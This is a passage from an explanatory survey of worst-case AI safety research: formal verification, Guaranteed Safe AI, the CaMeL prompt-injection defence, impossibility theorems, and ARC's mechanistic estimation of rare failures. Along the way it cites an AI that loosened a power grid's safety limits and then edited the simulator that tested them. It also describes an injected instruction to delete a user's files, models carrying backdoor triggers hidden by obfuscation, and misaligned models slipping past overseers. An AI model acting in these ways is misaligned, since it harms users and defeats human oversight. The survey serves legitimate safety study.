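
Cohen and colleagues assumed nothing about f, so the proof applies to any network. They also showed that nobody can prove a larger radius from p_A and p_B alone, because some classifier with those probabilities would fail just beyond R.

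In practice, nobody can calculate these probabilities exactly for a neural network, so the developer has to estimate them from samples, and the certificate holds only with high confidence. Suppose f gives every noisy copy the same class, and σ is 0.5. With 1,000 copies, the developer can certify a radius of about 1.4 at 95% confidence. To double the radius at the same confidence, they would need about 100 million copies.

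More noise allows a larger radius, but also makes the image harder to recognise. Cohen and colleagues measured this trade-off on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs in a thousand categories, choosing the best noise level for each radius:

| Certified radius | Correct on unaltered images | Correct and certified at this radius |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 67% | 49% |
| 1.0 | 57% | 37% |
| 2.0 | 57% | 19% |
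| 3.0 | 44% | 12% |

A radius of 1 would let an attacker change 1,000 pixels by 8 levels out of 255. If the attacker spread the change evenly over an ImageNet picture, each colour value would move by less than one level.

### Why a small distance says little about harm

The certificate guarantees that g's answer stays the same near x, but not that the answer is right. If g mislabels an image, the certificate guarantees only that g gives nearby images the same wrong label.

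It also applies only to inputs close to x. A spammer who pastes a coloured rectangle over a picture changes it by far more than any radius in the table. Similarly, if a model has a secret password, an input containing the password may be far from every ordinary input, so a developer could certify the neighbourhoods of a million ordinary inputs without covering that input.

With language, the distance between two inputs is an even less reliable sign of whether they mean the same thing. Adding "not" can reverse an instruction, and a translation can keep the meaning without sharing any words with the original.

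One benchmark in the verification competition tries to define closeness by meaning. Its designers generated many paraphrases of sentences such as a user's question about whether they are talking to a robot. They used a language model to convert each paraphrase into a list of numbers, then drew the smallest box that contained all the lists. The verifier had to prove that a small classifier gives the right answer everywhere in the box.

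That proof covers more than the listed paraphrases, but a new paraphrase could still fall outside the box. The verified classifier has only about 4,000 parameters, and the proof does not cover the language model that produces the numbers.

### The specification problem

A verifier also needs a specification, a precise statement of the behaviour it has to prove. People can write one for some systems, such as the competition's small networks for advising aircraft on how to avoid collisions. Each network has five inputs describing the aircraft's situation and five outputs for the possible advice, so engineers could write ten required properties as inequalities.

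Nobody can write such inequalities for "this AI never harms the people it serves". Whether an email is harmful depends on who will read it, what they will do and what they have agreed to. Kohli and colleagues noted that correct behaviour is often hard to state precisely, and suggested that systems might learn specifications from people's feedback. A specification learned this way would be another trained model, and it would also have bad inputs.

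In his February 2018 essay, Christiano treated complexity and specification as the two main obstacles to verification. He thought complexity might be manageable if developers could train the model to be easy to verify and the model satisfied the property with room to spare. The specification problem looked at first like an "unfixable deal-breaker". He suggested three ways around it, but found none of them satisfactory on its own.

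One is to use a slow, trusted model of the overseer as the specification. Let M(x, y) be this model's estimate of how catastrophic the overseer would find output y in response to input x. The verifier would then have to prove that

for every x in X, M(x, f(x)) is below some threshold.

The slow model doesn't have to run when people use the system, so it can use far more computation than would be practical for everyday work. If the proof succeeds, the fast model is as reliable as the slow one. But the developer still needs some reason to trust the slow model on every input.

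Christiano next suggested building up that trust in stages, using amplification. If developers had a trusted model of one person's judgement, they could combine many copies of it into a trusted model of a more capable overseer. They could then verify a fast model against that overseer, combine copies of the fast model, and repeat. The first stage would still need a trusted model to start from. Christiano hoped to make this stage easier by restricting the model to a narrow range of questions, using a weaker model, or replacing the person with a simple, explicit set of rules for reasoning.

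The third suggestion tries to avoid the need for the usual kind of specification. It starts from the observation that a verifier can shorten a proof by assuming a stronger attacker. In the example with y₁ and y₂, the simplest method in effect lets an attacker choose the two numbers independently, which no real input allows. If that attacker fails, every real attacker must fail too, so the verifier doesn't have to check the inputs one by one.

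Christiano proposed doing the same with a catastrophe detector, a program that classifies a model's output as catastrophic or not. Developers would extend the detector to cover the impossible cases available to the stronger attacker, then train an adversary to search those cases for catastrophes. The result would be a statistical argument rather than an ordinary proof, and Christiano did not work out exactly what it would guarantee.

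A critic objected that verifiers usually assume they can consult the specification quickly and without limit. Consulting a specification based on human judgement is slow and laborious, and the critic expected a worst-case guarantee to need orders of magnitude more consultations than training does. Christiano answered that it may not need so many if the safety property is easy to satisfy and the task is hard. Training would then use most of the model's capacity for the task, and verification might require few extra resources. Neither had evidence from a real system. Results on image classifiers support the critic so far, since verifying even a simple property of them has taken a lot of computation. But keeping a classifier's output constant under small changes to the image may be harder than avoiding malign failures.

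### Guaranteed Safe AI

A group of researchers proposed in 2024 to specify acceptable effects on the world, instead of acceptable outputs from a network. Their approach, Guaranteed Safe AI, has three parts:

- A world model describes mathematically how the AI's actions affect the world. It has to represent uncertainty, including cases where nobody knows the odds.
- A safety specification states which effects are acceptable.
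- A verifier produces a proof, which people can audit, that the AI meets the specification according to the world model.

The guarantee usually takes the form of a probability. If W is the world model, the verifier might prove that

P(the AI causes an unacceptable effect, according to W) ≤ ε.

*A list of core AI safety problems*, an essay by a supporter of this approach, accepts that nobody will know enough about the world to prove that an unlucky coincidence couldn't cause a catastrophe. It proposes calculating guaranteed bounds on the probability of a catastrophe with stochastic model checking, which works through the possible states of a system and the chances of moving between them.

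A reader of the essay doubted that this is feasible even in principle, because a realistic world model would have too many states. A world with only 100 independent yes-or-no features has about 10³⁰ states. The reader guessed that the plan was to learn a simplified model that groups similar states. That would make the calculation manageable, but the bound would be only as reliable as the simplified model.

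Other critics argue that formal proof suits systems with complete, explicit rules, and that physics, chemistry and biology offer no such rules for most real situations. Even with perfect rules, a verifier would need accurate data about the starting conditions. Großmann (2026), in *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient*, similarly argues that the guarantee depends on the chosen specification and world model, and that an accurate model of an open, changing environment is a strong assumption.

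These objections are weaker for restricted systems. Electrical engineers already have equations for the flow of power through a grid, and one of the verification competition's benchmarks uses them. A network predicts how to run the grid, and the verifier has to show that the network's prediction doesn't put voltages, power flows or generator output too far outside their limits.

Even there, a world model can leave out something important. In the example from Marklund and colleagues, an AI that managed a power grid loosened the safety limits and then edited the simulator that tested them. A proof about voltages would not prevent this if the world model did not include the computers that store the limits and run the tests. The model must cover more of the world when the AI has more freedom.

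In 2024, the British government's Advanced Research and Invention Agency launched Safeguarded AI, a £59 million programme to develop this approach. Its planned applications included energy grids, where the physical rules are relatively well understood.

### Keeping instructions separate from data

Developers can avoid much of the specification problem by proving a narrower property of the software around a model. *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (Debenedetti, Shumailov et al., 2025) describes CaMeL, a system that takes this approach to prompt injection.

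Suppose a user asks an assistant to find a colleague's address in some meeting notes and email her a report. An attacker has added a line to the notes that tells the assistant to delete the user's files. CaMeL handles the request in stages:

1. A planning model reads the user's request, but not the notes. It writes a short program: open the notes, find the address, send the report.
2. A second model, which has no access to tools, reads the notes and extracts the address.
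3. An ordinary program, with no neural network in it, carries out the plan. It records where each piece of data came from and who is allowed to see it, and checks every action against a list of rules.

The attacker's line cannot cause a deletion, because the plan does not include one and the model that reads the line cannot act. The attacker could still trick the second model into returning the wrong address. The rules address this. For example, they forbid the assistant to send a confidential report to an address from a file that outsiders can edit, unless the user approves.

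CaMeL guarantees that untrusted data cannot add steps to the plan and can reach a tool only in ways the rules allow. This holds even if an attacker completely fools the model that reads the data, so nobody has to verify that model. The adaptive attacks that broke most of the 12 defences in the study by Nasr and colleagues worked by finding text that fools a model. Against CaMeL, such text lets the attacker do only what the rules permit.

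CaMeL's guarantee does not cover every attack, since planted text can still make the assistant give the user a false summary. If somebody writes a bad rule, CaMeL will enforce it. The planning model also has to be trustworthy, because a misaligned planner could write a harmful program itself, and only the rules could block it. CaMeL therefore protects users from outsiders, but meets only part of Christiano's requirement.

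CaMeL also makes the assistant less useful. On AgentDojo, a standard set of tasks for AI assistants, it completed 77% of tasks, compared with 84% for an assistant without the defence. It has particular trouble when the user wants the assistant to follow instructions in a document, because the planner has no access to them. Großmann cites a 2026 argument by Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian that any fixed policy will either let through some attacks that manipulate context or block some legitimate requests. CaMeL blocks some legitimate requests in order to provide its guarantee.

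### What the impossibility results rule out

Several researchers have argued that general guarantees are impossible. Their theorems rest on different assumptions, and most leave developers more options than the papers' titles suggest.

Verifying a network of ReLU units is NP-complete, so a method that was fast on every such network would lead to fast methods for thousands of other problems that have resisted them for decades. One is deciding whether a list of conditions such as "A or B or not C" can all be true at once. The verification competition includes networks that encode this problem. For v variables and c conditions, the network has v inputs and a single hidden layer of c + 2v units. Some input produces a forbidden output exactly when all the conditions can be true together, so a verifier that proves the network safe also proves that the conditions conflict. With 100 variables, there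 are about 10³⁰ true/false combinations to rule out.

The result makes it very unlikely that any verifier is fast on every network, but a particular network may still be easy to verify, and developers can choose networks that are easier. The best tool's 94% success rate shows that many cases are manageable, though the organisers and entrants chose problems that today's tools had some chance of solving. The theory is more discouraging for transformers. Großmann cites a proof that checking even simple properties of one idealised kind of transformer can require memory that grows exponentially with the size of the problem.

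In *The Alignment Trap*, Yao (2025) draws much broader conclusions from such results. Yao claims that safe policies have "measure zero" among all possible policies, which means that a policy picked at random would have no chance of being safe. But developers don't pick policies at random. A number picked at random between 0 and 1 also has no chance of being exactly one half, yet anyone can write down one half. Yao also argues that people use machine learning because they cannot list all the rules they want, and that making it safe would require the same list. This would be a serious problem for a method that needs a complete specification, but a less serious one for a method that restricts what the AI can do, as CaMeL does, or that only needs the AI to avoid working against its overseers.

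No checker can always tell whether an AI agent will ever cause harm if the agent can be any program. Given any program P, we can build an agent that runs P and then does something harmful. The agent causes harm exactly when P finishes, so a checker that worked on every agent could also tell whether any program finishes. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no program can do this. Großmann cites versions of the argument for AI by Alfonseca and colleagues (2021) and Agarwal (2026).

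This rules out a checker that gives a correct yes or no for every possible agent. A checker that approves only agents it can prove safe is still possible, and a developer could still build an agent together with a proof of its safety. The result also does not apply to an agent that must stop after an hour, because a checker could in principle run the agent to the end on each possible input.

Whether a single network with a limited input length has a bad input is also decidable, because the number of possible inputs is finite. If there are 100,000 possible tokens (words or parts of words), there are 10⁵⁰⁰⁰ inputs of 1,000 tokens. Trying them all would take an impossible amount of computation, but a clever proof might make that unnecessary.

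Großmann cites a 2026 theorem by Ball and colleagues that some models have harmful prompts which no filter much weaker than the model can distinguish from harmless ones. A developer therefore cannot count on one such filter to protect every possible model. The theorem does not show that the models people actually build have such prompts, and it does not rule out filters that use as much computation as the model or read its internal activity.

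*Robust AI Security and Alignment* (Vassilev, 2025) concludes from Gödel's incompleteness theorem that some harmful prompts will get past any set of guardrails. Gödel showed that any consistent set of rules for proving facts about arithmetic leaves some true statements unproved. The unprovable statement in Vassilev's proof is that every program that outputs a certain prompt is longer than some length n. This statement is about how far the prompt can be compressed, and a filter can block the prompt without that information. A filter that blocks everything, or accepts only a hundred approved questions, lets no harmful prompt through. The theorem therefore does not support the conclusion, although experience with real guardrails gives other reasons to doubt that they will catch everything.

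In a November 2026 paper that brings many of these results together, Großmann concludes that AI safety is an ongoing challenge that nobody can settle permanently by verifying some property of a model. This is partly because people's values conflict and change, so there is no fixed target to verify, and partly because even a fixed target comes with no general guarantee, and rare failures add up at a large enough scale. Großmann also argues that individually aligned AI systems can still cause harm together.

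Großmann concedes that restricted systems escape the impossibility results. Narrow, well-specified goals can be achievable under restricted conditions, and the worst-case theorems do not show that every system or property is hard to verify. For Christiano's purposes, this concession matters more than the theorems, because he needed only one way of building AI that is both secure and competitive, not a method that could certify every possible AI. It is still unknown whether a system restricted enough to verify can do what people would otherwise use an unrestricted one for.

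If developers build a broadly useful system from many restricted parts, certifying each part does not automatically certify the whole. *CAGE* (2026) proves this for AI agents that act on information from software tools. Suppose an agent may pay invoices of up to £100 from one account and up to £90 from another. A tool reports an invoice for £88 on the first account, but the true amount could be up to £5 higher, and the tool may have confused the two accounts. If only the amount is wrong, the agent pays at most £93, which is under the £100 limit. If only the account is wrong, it pays £88, which is under the £90 limit. But if both are wrong, the agent could pay £93 from the account with the £90 limit. To rule that out, the developer has to prove that the payment is safe under every combination of errors, and the number of combinations grows quickly as the agent relies on more tools.

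## Estimating rare failures from a model's weights

A proof that a model never fails catastrophically has to cover every allowed input, and nobody can yet produce one for a large language model. Random tests are easy to run, but n of them will usually miss a failure much rarer than one in n. The Alignment Research Center (ARC) is looking for a way to estimate, from a model's weights, how often the model would fail catastrophically. Such an estimate can be wrong, unlike a proof, but it might reveal a risk of failures that no test has triggered.

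### Training down an estimate

The Alignment Research Center's *Competing with sampling* (2025) starts from a catastrophe detector C, which returns 1 if a model's output is catastrophic and 0 if it is not. C could be a group of language models that investigates each output at length, which would be too slow for checking everything a model does in use. If M is the model and D is a distribution over inputs, the quantity of interest is

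P(C(M(x)) = 1), for x drawn from D.

Developers would adjust D to make this probability as high as possible, while training M to make it as low as possible.

Adversarial training is a special case, in which the estimate comes from the failures that the adversary finds. But an estimate does not have to come from examples of failure, as Wu and Hilton (2024) point out in *Estimating the probabilities of rare outputs in language models*. If developers can calculate it from the weights, and the calculation shows how each weight affects the result, gradient descent can lower the estimate directly. Developers could then train against a failure before anyone had found an input that causes it.

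Wu and Hilton give an example in which it is easy to estimate the probability of an output but infeasible to find an input that produces it. Suppose a program outputs the 256-bit hash of its input. An adversary would need an impossible amount of computation to find an input with one particular hash. But a good hash function's outputs behave like random numbers, so the chance of any particular output is about 2⁻²⁵⁶.

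Knowing how a system is built can greatly reduce the number of tests needed to estimate how often it fails. Suppose C returns 1 only when three conditions all hold, each with a probability of one in a million. If we can tell from the structure of M, C and D that the conditions are independent, the chance of a catastrophe is 10⁻¹⁸. Estimating that by sampling would take about 10¹⁸ runs, while estimating the probability of each condition separately takes about three million in total.

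The choice of D matters too. *Low probability estimation* (Hilton, 2025) describes a model that behaves well until it detects that the year is 2032. To catch such a model, D has to give at least a tiny probability to every input that could occur in use, including inputs that nobody can produce yet, such as the factors of RSA-2048. With a distribution this wide, even a good model might accidentally produce something that looks catastrophic. Wu and Hilton therefore want a definition of catastrophe strict enough that a model could not meet it by chance.

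### What makes an estimate mechanistic

The Alignment Research Center (ARC) calls an estimate mechanistic if it comes from reasoning about how a system works, without assuming that unseen cases resemble seen ones. The term has no formal definition. ARC's Michael Winer adds that this restriction applies to a model's parts as well as the whole. If the activations of two neurons rise and fall together on 100 inputs, a mechanistic estimate can't rely on them doing so on other inputs.

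Winer illustrates the idea with prime factors. The number 10 is 2 × 5, so it has an even number of prime factors, while 12 is 2 × 2 × 3 and has an odd number. The task is to estimate what share of the numbers from 1 to 2³⁰, about a billion, have an even count. Suppose someone checks 1,000 of them at random and finds that 520 have an even count.

| | Sampling estimate | Mechanistic estimate |
|---|---|---|
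| Assumption about unchecked numbers | They resemble the checked ones | Half have an even count, and one number's count says nothing about another's |
| Estimated share with an even count | 52% | 50.000002% |
| Typical error if the mechanistic assumption holds | 1.6 percentage points | 0.0015 percentage points |

The mechanistic estimate uses the same 1,000 checks, but the 20 extra even counts change only the total for those 1,000 numbers. Choosing the numbers at random is allowed, because the rule forbids only extrapolating from the checked numbers to the others.

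The accuracy of the mechanistic estimate depends on its assumptions, and in this case there are good grounds for them. Mathematicians have proved that the split is about even over large ranges, and Winer notes that the second assumption follows from the Riemann hypothesis, a statement about how the prime numbers are distributed. In other cases, a natural assumption fails. One example is a circuit that outputs 1 when "x₁ and x₂" and "x₂ and x₃" are both true, where each of the three inputs is true half the time. Each pair is true a quarter of the time, so an estimator that treats the pairs as independent predicts 1/16. The right answer is 1/8, because x₂ appears in both pairs. ARC claims that whenever an estimate of this kind is wrong, there is a reason, and that an estimator given that reason can correct for it.

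Suppose a simple calculation predicts that a program with n-bit inputs outputs 0 on average, and the estimator then runs it on 100 inputs and gets 1 every time. ARC holds that a mechanistic estimator should still put the average output at 100/2ⁿ, which is practically zero, unless it has an explanation of why the program outputs 1. If 1 stands for a catastrophe, the estimator would report almost no danger after 100 catastrophes in 100 tests. Developers would notice that error, but they would miss it if an incomplete explanation left out a failure that never came up in testing. ARC responds that a program that always outputs 1 has a short explanation, which the estimator should be given.

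### An early trial on small language models

Wu and Hilton compared ways of estimating rare events in transformers with one, two and four layers. Their inputs were strings of tokens drawn independently, such as fragments of Python code or English words. The rare event, a harmless stand-in for a catastrophe, was the model ranking one particular token as the most likely to come next. They chose tokens for which this happened between once in 100,000 and once in a billion inputs, and established the true rates by running each model about 4.3 billion times. The methods under test could run a model only 65,536 times, so plain sampling would usually have produced no examples of the event.

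One approach was importance sampling. Wu and Hilton applied it to inputs, drawing more of those likely to produce the target token, and Angell and colleagues later applied it to models' answers. In the other approach, activation extrapolation, Wu and Hilton ran ordinary inputs through the model, recorded its final activations, fitted a probability distribution to them, and used the distribution's tail to estimate the rare event's probability. The better of this method's two versions split each recorded activation into two uncorrelated parts and treated them as independent. Combining every first part with every second part turned 65,536 records into about 4.3 billion artificial ones.

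Importance sampling performed best, and both approaches beat plain sampling. The weaker form of activation extrapolation, which fitted a bell curve, was barely better than always guessing the same number. Wu and Hilton were still interested in activation extrapolation. Importance sampling works only if it finds inputs that cause the event, so training against its estimate is much the same as adversarial training. Activation extrapolation needs no such input, but it isn't mechanistic by Winer's definition either, because it assumes unseen activations follow a pattern fitted to seen ones.

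The failures studied in the experiment were also very different from the ones that matter. A developer worried about a single token could filter it out, but a real catastrophe would probably involve a long series of outputs and actions.

### The matching sampling principle

In 2025, ARC set itself a clearer standard, the matching sampling principle. ARC conjectures that a mechanistic estimator, given a good enough explanation of the network, can always do at least as well as sampling with the same amount of computation.

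Let θ be the weights of a network, which takes a random input x and a second input c, called the context. The estimator receives θ, c, an explanation π and a tolerance ε. The principle says that every architecture has an estimator, and every θ has an explanation of at most about the same length as θ, such that for every ε:

- the estimator takes no more time than about 1/ε² runs of the network
- its squared error, averaged over contexts, is at most ε² times the average variance of the network's output
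- it is mechanistic

Sampling 1/ε² inputs would give the same error on average. The context is there to keep π from simply containing the answer, since a short explanation cannot list the answers for every possible context.

People don't need to be able to understand the explanation, which ARC expects to be in a formal language and perhaps as long and incomprehensible as the network itself. Most research on interpreting neural networks aims instead at a partial understanding that people can follow.

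ARC believes the principle because it thinks a surprising result must have either a cause or a source of chance small enough to check. Suppose a simple calculation predicts that a circuit outputs 1 half the time, but the true figure is 49%. Sampling needs about 10,000 runs to detect the difference. Parts of the circuit may share inputs in a way the calculation ignored, and the explanation can include this. Or perhaps only ten input bits matter, and 49% of their 1,024 combinations happen to give 1. The explanation can then list the ten bits, and the estimator can try every combination in 1,024 runs.

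Wu, Lecomte and colleagues call the conjecture bold in *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (2026). It would imply, for example, that someone could estimate how often one chess-playing network beats another by reasoning about the rules and the two networks' strategies, without having them play.

Matching the accuracy of sampling would not be enough to catch rare catastrophes. If a catastrophe has a probability of 10⁻¹², an estimator that is only as accurate as a million samples could be off by about 10⁻⁹, a thousand times the true probability. ARC expects that an estimator that matches sampling on every network, including the least structured, will do far better on trained networks because it can exploit their structure, but this is a hope that the principle does not guarantee.

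The original principle remains open, but a stronger conjecture, that a mechanistic estimator can always beat sampling by a logarithmic factor, has failed. *On cumulative squared error for mechanistic estimators* (Hilton, Brownlie and colleagues, December 2026) reports estimators that achieve this for several problems, such as estimating what fraction of true/false assignments satisfy a random list of logical conditions. It also reports a counterexample, which an internal OpenAI model found during a collaboration between the two organisations.

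### Wide random networks

The best evidence for the approach comes from Wu and colleagues. They studied multilayer perceptrons, a simple type of network in which each layer multiplies its inputs by a matrix of weights and then replaces negative results with zero. The weights were random, as they are before training, and the inputs were drawn at random from a bell curve. The researchers tried to estimate the network's average output from its weights, without running it.

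A tiny network shows how this is possible. Let x₁ and x₂ be independent draws from the standard bell curve. One unit receives 0.6x₁ + 0.8x₂ and another receives 0.8x₁ − 0.6x₂. These two inputs also follow the standard bell curve and are independent. Each unit replaces negative values with zero, so its average is 1/√(2π), or about 0.399. The network outputs twice the first unit minus the second, so its average output is also about 0.399. Sampling would need about 17,000 runs to estimate that average to within 0.01.

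The example is exact because the sums in the first layer follow a bell curve. After the negative values become zero, the results no longer do, so deeper layers need a fuller description. Wu and colleagues use cumulants, a series of numbers that describe a distribution. The first-order cumulants are the averages, and the second-order ones are the variances and covariances. Those of third and higher order measure how far the distribution departs from a bell curve, for which they are all zero. The method chooses a highest order K and works through the network:

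1. Write down the cumulants of the inputs, which have mean 0, variance 1 and no others.
2. At each matrix of weights, calculate the cumulants of the weighted sums.
3. Where negative values become zero, replace this step with an approximating polynomial, and use it to update the cumulants up to order K.
4. Repeat for each layer, and return the average of the output.

Wide networks suit this method because each unit adds up many small contributions, so the sum is close to a bell curve and the discarded cumulants are small. For a network with n units per layer, the squared error shrinks in proportion to 1/nᴷ. However, cumulants that involve the same unit more than once do not shrink as the network gets wider, so they need more exact treatment. When Wu and colleagues removed that treatment and one other correction, the error stopped falling with width.

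They proved that, for a fixed number of layers and a small enough error ε, their best method takes time proportional to n/ε², compared with n²/ε² for sampling. The proof covers polynomial activation functions, and they tested the method on ordinary networks 256 units wide. It beat sampling by a factor of about 1,000 with two hidden layers, and by a factor of 10 to 100 with four. With eight, it did worse than sampling when K reached 4. These figures count arithmetic operations. In running time, the method is often slower than sampling because nobody has yet optimised the code.

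The advantage was larger for rare events. Wu and colleagues changed the network's last step to output whether a value exceeded 3, and gave their method about as much computation as drawing 5,695 samples. For probabilities of around one in 570,000, its typical error was below 30%, while sampling would nearly always have given an estimate of zero. It remained more accurate than the other methods until the probabilities were nearly 100 times smaller.

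The estimates also worked for training, though slightly less efficiently than ordinary training. A network 8 units wide learned to imitate a random network 16 units wide by gradient descent on the calculated difference between them, without any sample inputs.

All the networks in the main results were untrained, so they had no learned behaviour and no trigger to find. *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* (Alignment Research Center (ARC), 2026) compares them to the base case of a proof by induction, with each step of training as the inductive step. In a trained network, a few high-order cumulants may carry much of what the network has learned, and this method would discard them. *Mechanistic estimation for expectations of random products* (Hilton, Robinson and colleagues, 2026) extends the approach to other random problems, but none of these has learned parameters either. ARC has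 also reported progress on networks with one very wide hidden layer, where only the last set of weights is trained.

### A contest for better estimators

The Alignment Research Center (ARC) and the competition platform AIcrowd opened the task to the public in 2026. Entrants had to estimate the average outputs of random networks within a fixed budget of arithmetic operations. They could use any method, including sampling, but ARC wrote in *Announcing the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge* that it strongly expected the best possible algorithms to be mechanistic.

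AIcrowd's *Phase 2 of the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge is live* (2026) reports that Phase 1 used networks 256 units wide and 32 layers deep, and that the best methods tended to be variations on sampling. A participant's survey, *A technique census of Phase 1*, reports that with K set to 3, the gain of ARC's own method over sampling fell from 46-fold at four layers to 1.3-fold at 32, where the method also became unstable. Errors in the estimated averages accumulate from layer to layer.

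Several teams used mechanistic estimates within a sampling method. One used them to decide which neurons needed sampling. Another calculated the average activity at the sixth layer, compared it with the average in its samples, and used the difference to correct the final result, which improved accuracy by a factor of 2.4. The survey covers only published methods, so it leaves out the leading entrants, who published nothing.

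Wu and colleagues conjecture that their method's error depends on the ratio of layers to width, raised to the power K. In Phase 1 that ratio was 1/8, compared with 1/64 for the four-layer networks on which the method had worked well. For Phase 2, which closed on 17 October 2026, the organisers brought the ratio back to 1/64 by switching to networks 1,024 units wide and 16 layers deep, though they still expected depth to be a challenge.

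Phase 1 is evidence against ARC's current methods. It is weaker evidence against the matching sampling principle, which is only that a good mechanistic estimator exists, because a contest can't rule out an estimator that nobody has found. The principle is also hard to refute because "mechanistic" has no formal definition, although a precise version of it can fail, as the logarithmic conjecture did.

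### When a network's workings are hidden

The main obstacle to analysing a finished network is that it could be obfuscated, and better formulas would not remove this obstacle. Most cryptographers believe that indistinguishability obfuscation is possible. Winer describes this as rewriting a program so that nobody with realistic computing power can learn more from its code than from its inputs and outputs. If someone obfuscated a model containing a secret password in this way, studying its weights would reveal no more than testing it.

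The Alignment Research Center has a theory of when a defender can detect such triggers, set out in *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation* (2024). It describes a game:

1. An attacker picks a function f from a known class.
2. Chance picks a trigger from the distribution of inputs.
3. The attacker replaces f with another function from the class, f*, which gives a different answer on the trigger but agrees with f on all except a fraction ε of inputs.
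4. The defender receives f* and a single input, which is either the trigger or a fresh random input, and has to say which it is.

If functions in the class are easy to learn from examples, the defender can win. The defender runs f* on random inputs, trains a new function on the answers, and checks whether the new function and f* agree on the suspicious input. Suppose ε is one in a million and learning takes 1,000 examples. The chance that any of the examples contains an altered answer is at most 0.1%. The new function will almost certainly have learned from f's answers alone, so it will probably disagree with f* on the trigger. This method depends on the trigger being random, because an attacker who chose it could look for an input that the new function would also get wrong.

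With unlimited computing power, the defender can win when ε is small compared with 1 divided by the class's VC dimension, the measure of richness that appeared in the guarantee for Rejectron. With realistic computing power, a class that is efficient to learn is also efficient to defend. The reverse is not always true, and for small decision trees, detecting triggers is easier than learning. But if indistinguishability obfuscation exists, an attacker who can use any circuit of moderate size can hide a trigger from every efficient defender. Large neural networks can compute such circuits, so under the same assumption no efficient defence can work for all of them. The networks that ordinary training produces may be easier to defend, but the theorem does not prove this.

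ARC hopes to avoid the problem by running a second process alongside training that records each piece of structure as gradient descent adds it to the weights. Similarly, someone who sees a program before its author obfuscates it doesn't need to reverse the obfuscation. ARC's "train and explain" version of the matching sampling principle is the conjecture that every training algorithm has a corresponding explaining algorithm, which sees the same random choices, takes about as long, and produces an explanation good enough for the estimator. If the two took equally long, training would require twice as much computation, which ARC considers well worth it to avoid a catastrophe.

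Even if the conjecture is true, it would help only those who can observe training. An outside inspector who receives finished weights, or a developer who starts from somebody else's model, would still face the problem of obfuscation.

### What is still missing

ARC says the largest gap in its work is the step from random networks to trained ones. Winer writes that ARC does not fully understand even one non-trivial problem of finding structure and passing it to an estimator. ARC's best guess is that an explanation should be a kind of compression. The weights of AlphaZero, a program that learned board games by playing against itself, have a very short description, because the rules of the games, the learning algorithm and a random seed determine them all. But recovering the weights from that description means repeating the whole training run. A useful explanation may therefore have to be a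 series of programs, each longer than the last but faster to run. Winer expects good toy examples to help greatly, and would take continued failure to find them as a serious warning.

Estimators also need to handle real inputs. The random networks received numbers from a known formula, but no formula describes what people ask a chatbot. Winer accepts that developers will have to learn what inputs to expect from samples, and thinks this is safe because training has selected the model's weights, but not the data, to look good to people and possibly to fool them. Developers could fit a model of the inputs to real examples, then reason mechanistically about what the network does with such inputs. The safety argument is weaker when an attacker chooses the inputs, since the attacker may send ones that past data made look impossible. ARC has spent very little time on the problem.

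The scheme also needs a target to align the model to. The detector C can be slow, but it has to be a well-defined function that scores outputs or states of the world. It also has to distinguish actions that improve things from actions that only persuade the user that things have improved. Otherwise a model more capable than C could fool it, and the estimated chance of catastrophe would fall while the real chance did not. ARC proposes training against cases in which C approves an output for an unusual reason. This is the anomaly detection work that ARC has mostly put on hold. Winer calls the choice of target the most neglected part of the research.

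In *Returning to ARC*, Christiano says the plan depends on two assumptions. The first is that every regularity in a computation has a good explanation, which he thinks is very likely. The second is that finding the explanation is not much harder than finding the behaviour through training, which he thinks is less likely than not. Nobody can yet predict how often a model such as GPT-5.6 will solve simple, randomly generated maths problems without running it. If ARC's approach is going to fail, Christiano sees a significant chance that its researchers will find out within six to twelve months.

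## How much worst-case security to demand

Nobody has yet shown that a competitive method for training large models meets Christiano's requirement. Researchers still have to choose what to work on and companies which models to release, so both need to know when a weaker standard is enough. Christiano set his standard for research, in a 2017 essay. He thought trying things and seeing what happens was a bad way to do alignment research at the time, but left open whether it was a good way to build AI.

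### Five reasons to assume the worst

In *Worst-case thinking in AI alignment* (2021), Buck Shlegeris of Redwood Research distinguished several reasons to assume that things will go as badly as they can. Each reason calls for a different answer to someone who objects that a scenario is far-fetched.

| Reason | Example | Answer to "that is far-fetched" |
|---|---|---|
| Something is optimising against you | An unaligned AI proposes plans, and ten clever people look for traps in them | The bad plan is unusual, but a powerful process is selecting for plans like it |
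| Most of the options are bad | Most of the models that training could find are misaligned | It isn't far-fetched, and we should argue about how common the bad options are |
| You want a general solution | A cryptographer assumes that an eavesdropper reads every message | Perhaps, but a solution to the hard case also works in easier ones |
| Effort matters most in bad scenarios | A researcher who thinks disaster unlikely prepares for a world where it is a serious possibility | Perhaps, but extra work makes the most difference there |
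| Many small risks add up | A terrorist joins the team that labels the training data and poisons it | It probably won't happen, but it is worth preventing along with all the others |

Shlegeris wrote the essay after noticing that he had confused two of these reasons. Suppose a misaligned model can get past its overseers in ten ways, and the developers block nine. The model uses the tenth, so the developers have gained little. Now suppose training is equally likely to produce any of 1,000 models, ten of which are dangerous. Ruling out nine of those ten cuts the risk from 1% to about 0.1%, because gradient descent isn't optimizing for a dangerous model.

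That calculation fails if training favours dangerous models, which can happen when a flawed grader rewards answers that exploit its errors. The developer then has to consider the worst case again.

The claim that most options are bad is also disputed. Hubinger and colleagues argued that training has more ways to reach a deceptive model than a robustly aligned one. *Many arguments for AI x-risk are wrong*, which quotes researchers Nora Belrose and Quintin Pope at length, dismisses this kind of counting as practically no evidence. Counting possible models is informative only if training is about equally likely to find each of them. Most functions that fit a training set would give wrong answers on new data, but trained networks usually do well on it, so training clearly doesn't choose among these functions at random. This weakens the counting argument, but it doesn't show that training favours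 aligned models.

The argument about effort rests on some arithmetic. Suppose the chance p that things go well is a logistic function of how far alignment research has progressed compared with how hard the problem is:

p = 1/(1 + e^−(progress − difficulty)).

A little extra progress then raises p at a rate of p(1 − p). The rate is 0.25 when p is 50%, but only about 0.01 when p is 1% or 99%, so the same work raises p about 25 times as much at 50%. Someone who thinks disaster has a 5% chance should therefore prepare for a world worse than they expect, while someone who thinks it has a 95% chance should prepare for a better one. Neither should concentrate on the very worst worlds, where extra work hardly changes the outcome. Jacob Steinhardt, a machine-learning researcher, added that worlds where p is near 50% are not always the best ones to work on, since other people may already be working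 on them and the problem may be easier to solve in milder worlds.

The argument from many small risks depends just as much on the numbers, so a long list of dangers is not enough by itself to justify much work on them. If 100 independent scenarios each have a 1% chance of causing a disaster, the chance that at least one does is 63%, but if each has a one in 10,000 chance, that figure falls to 1%.

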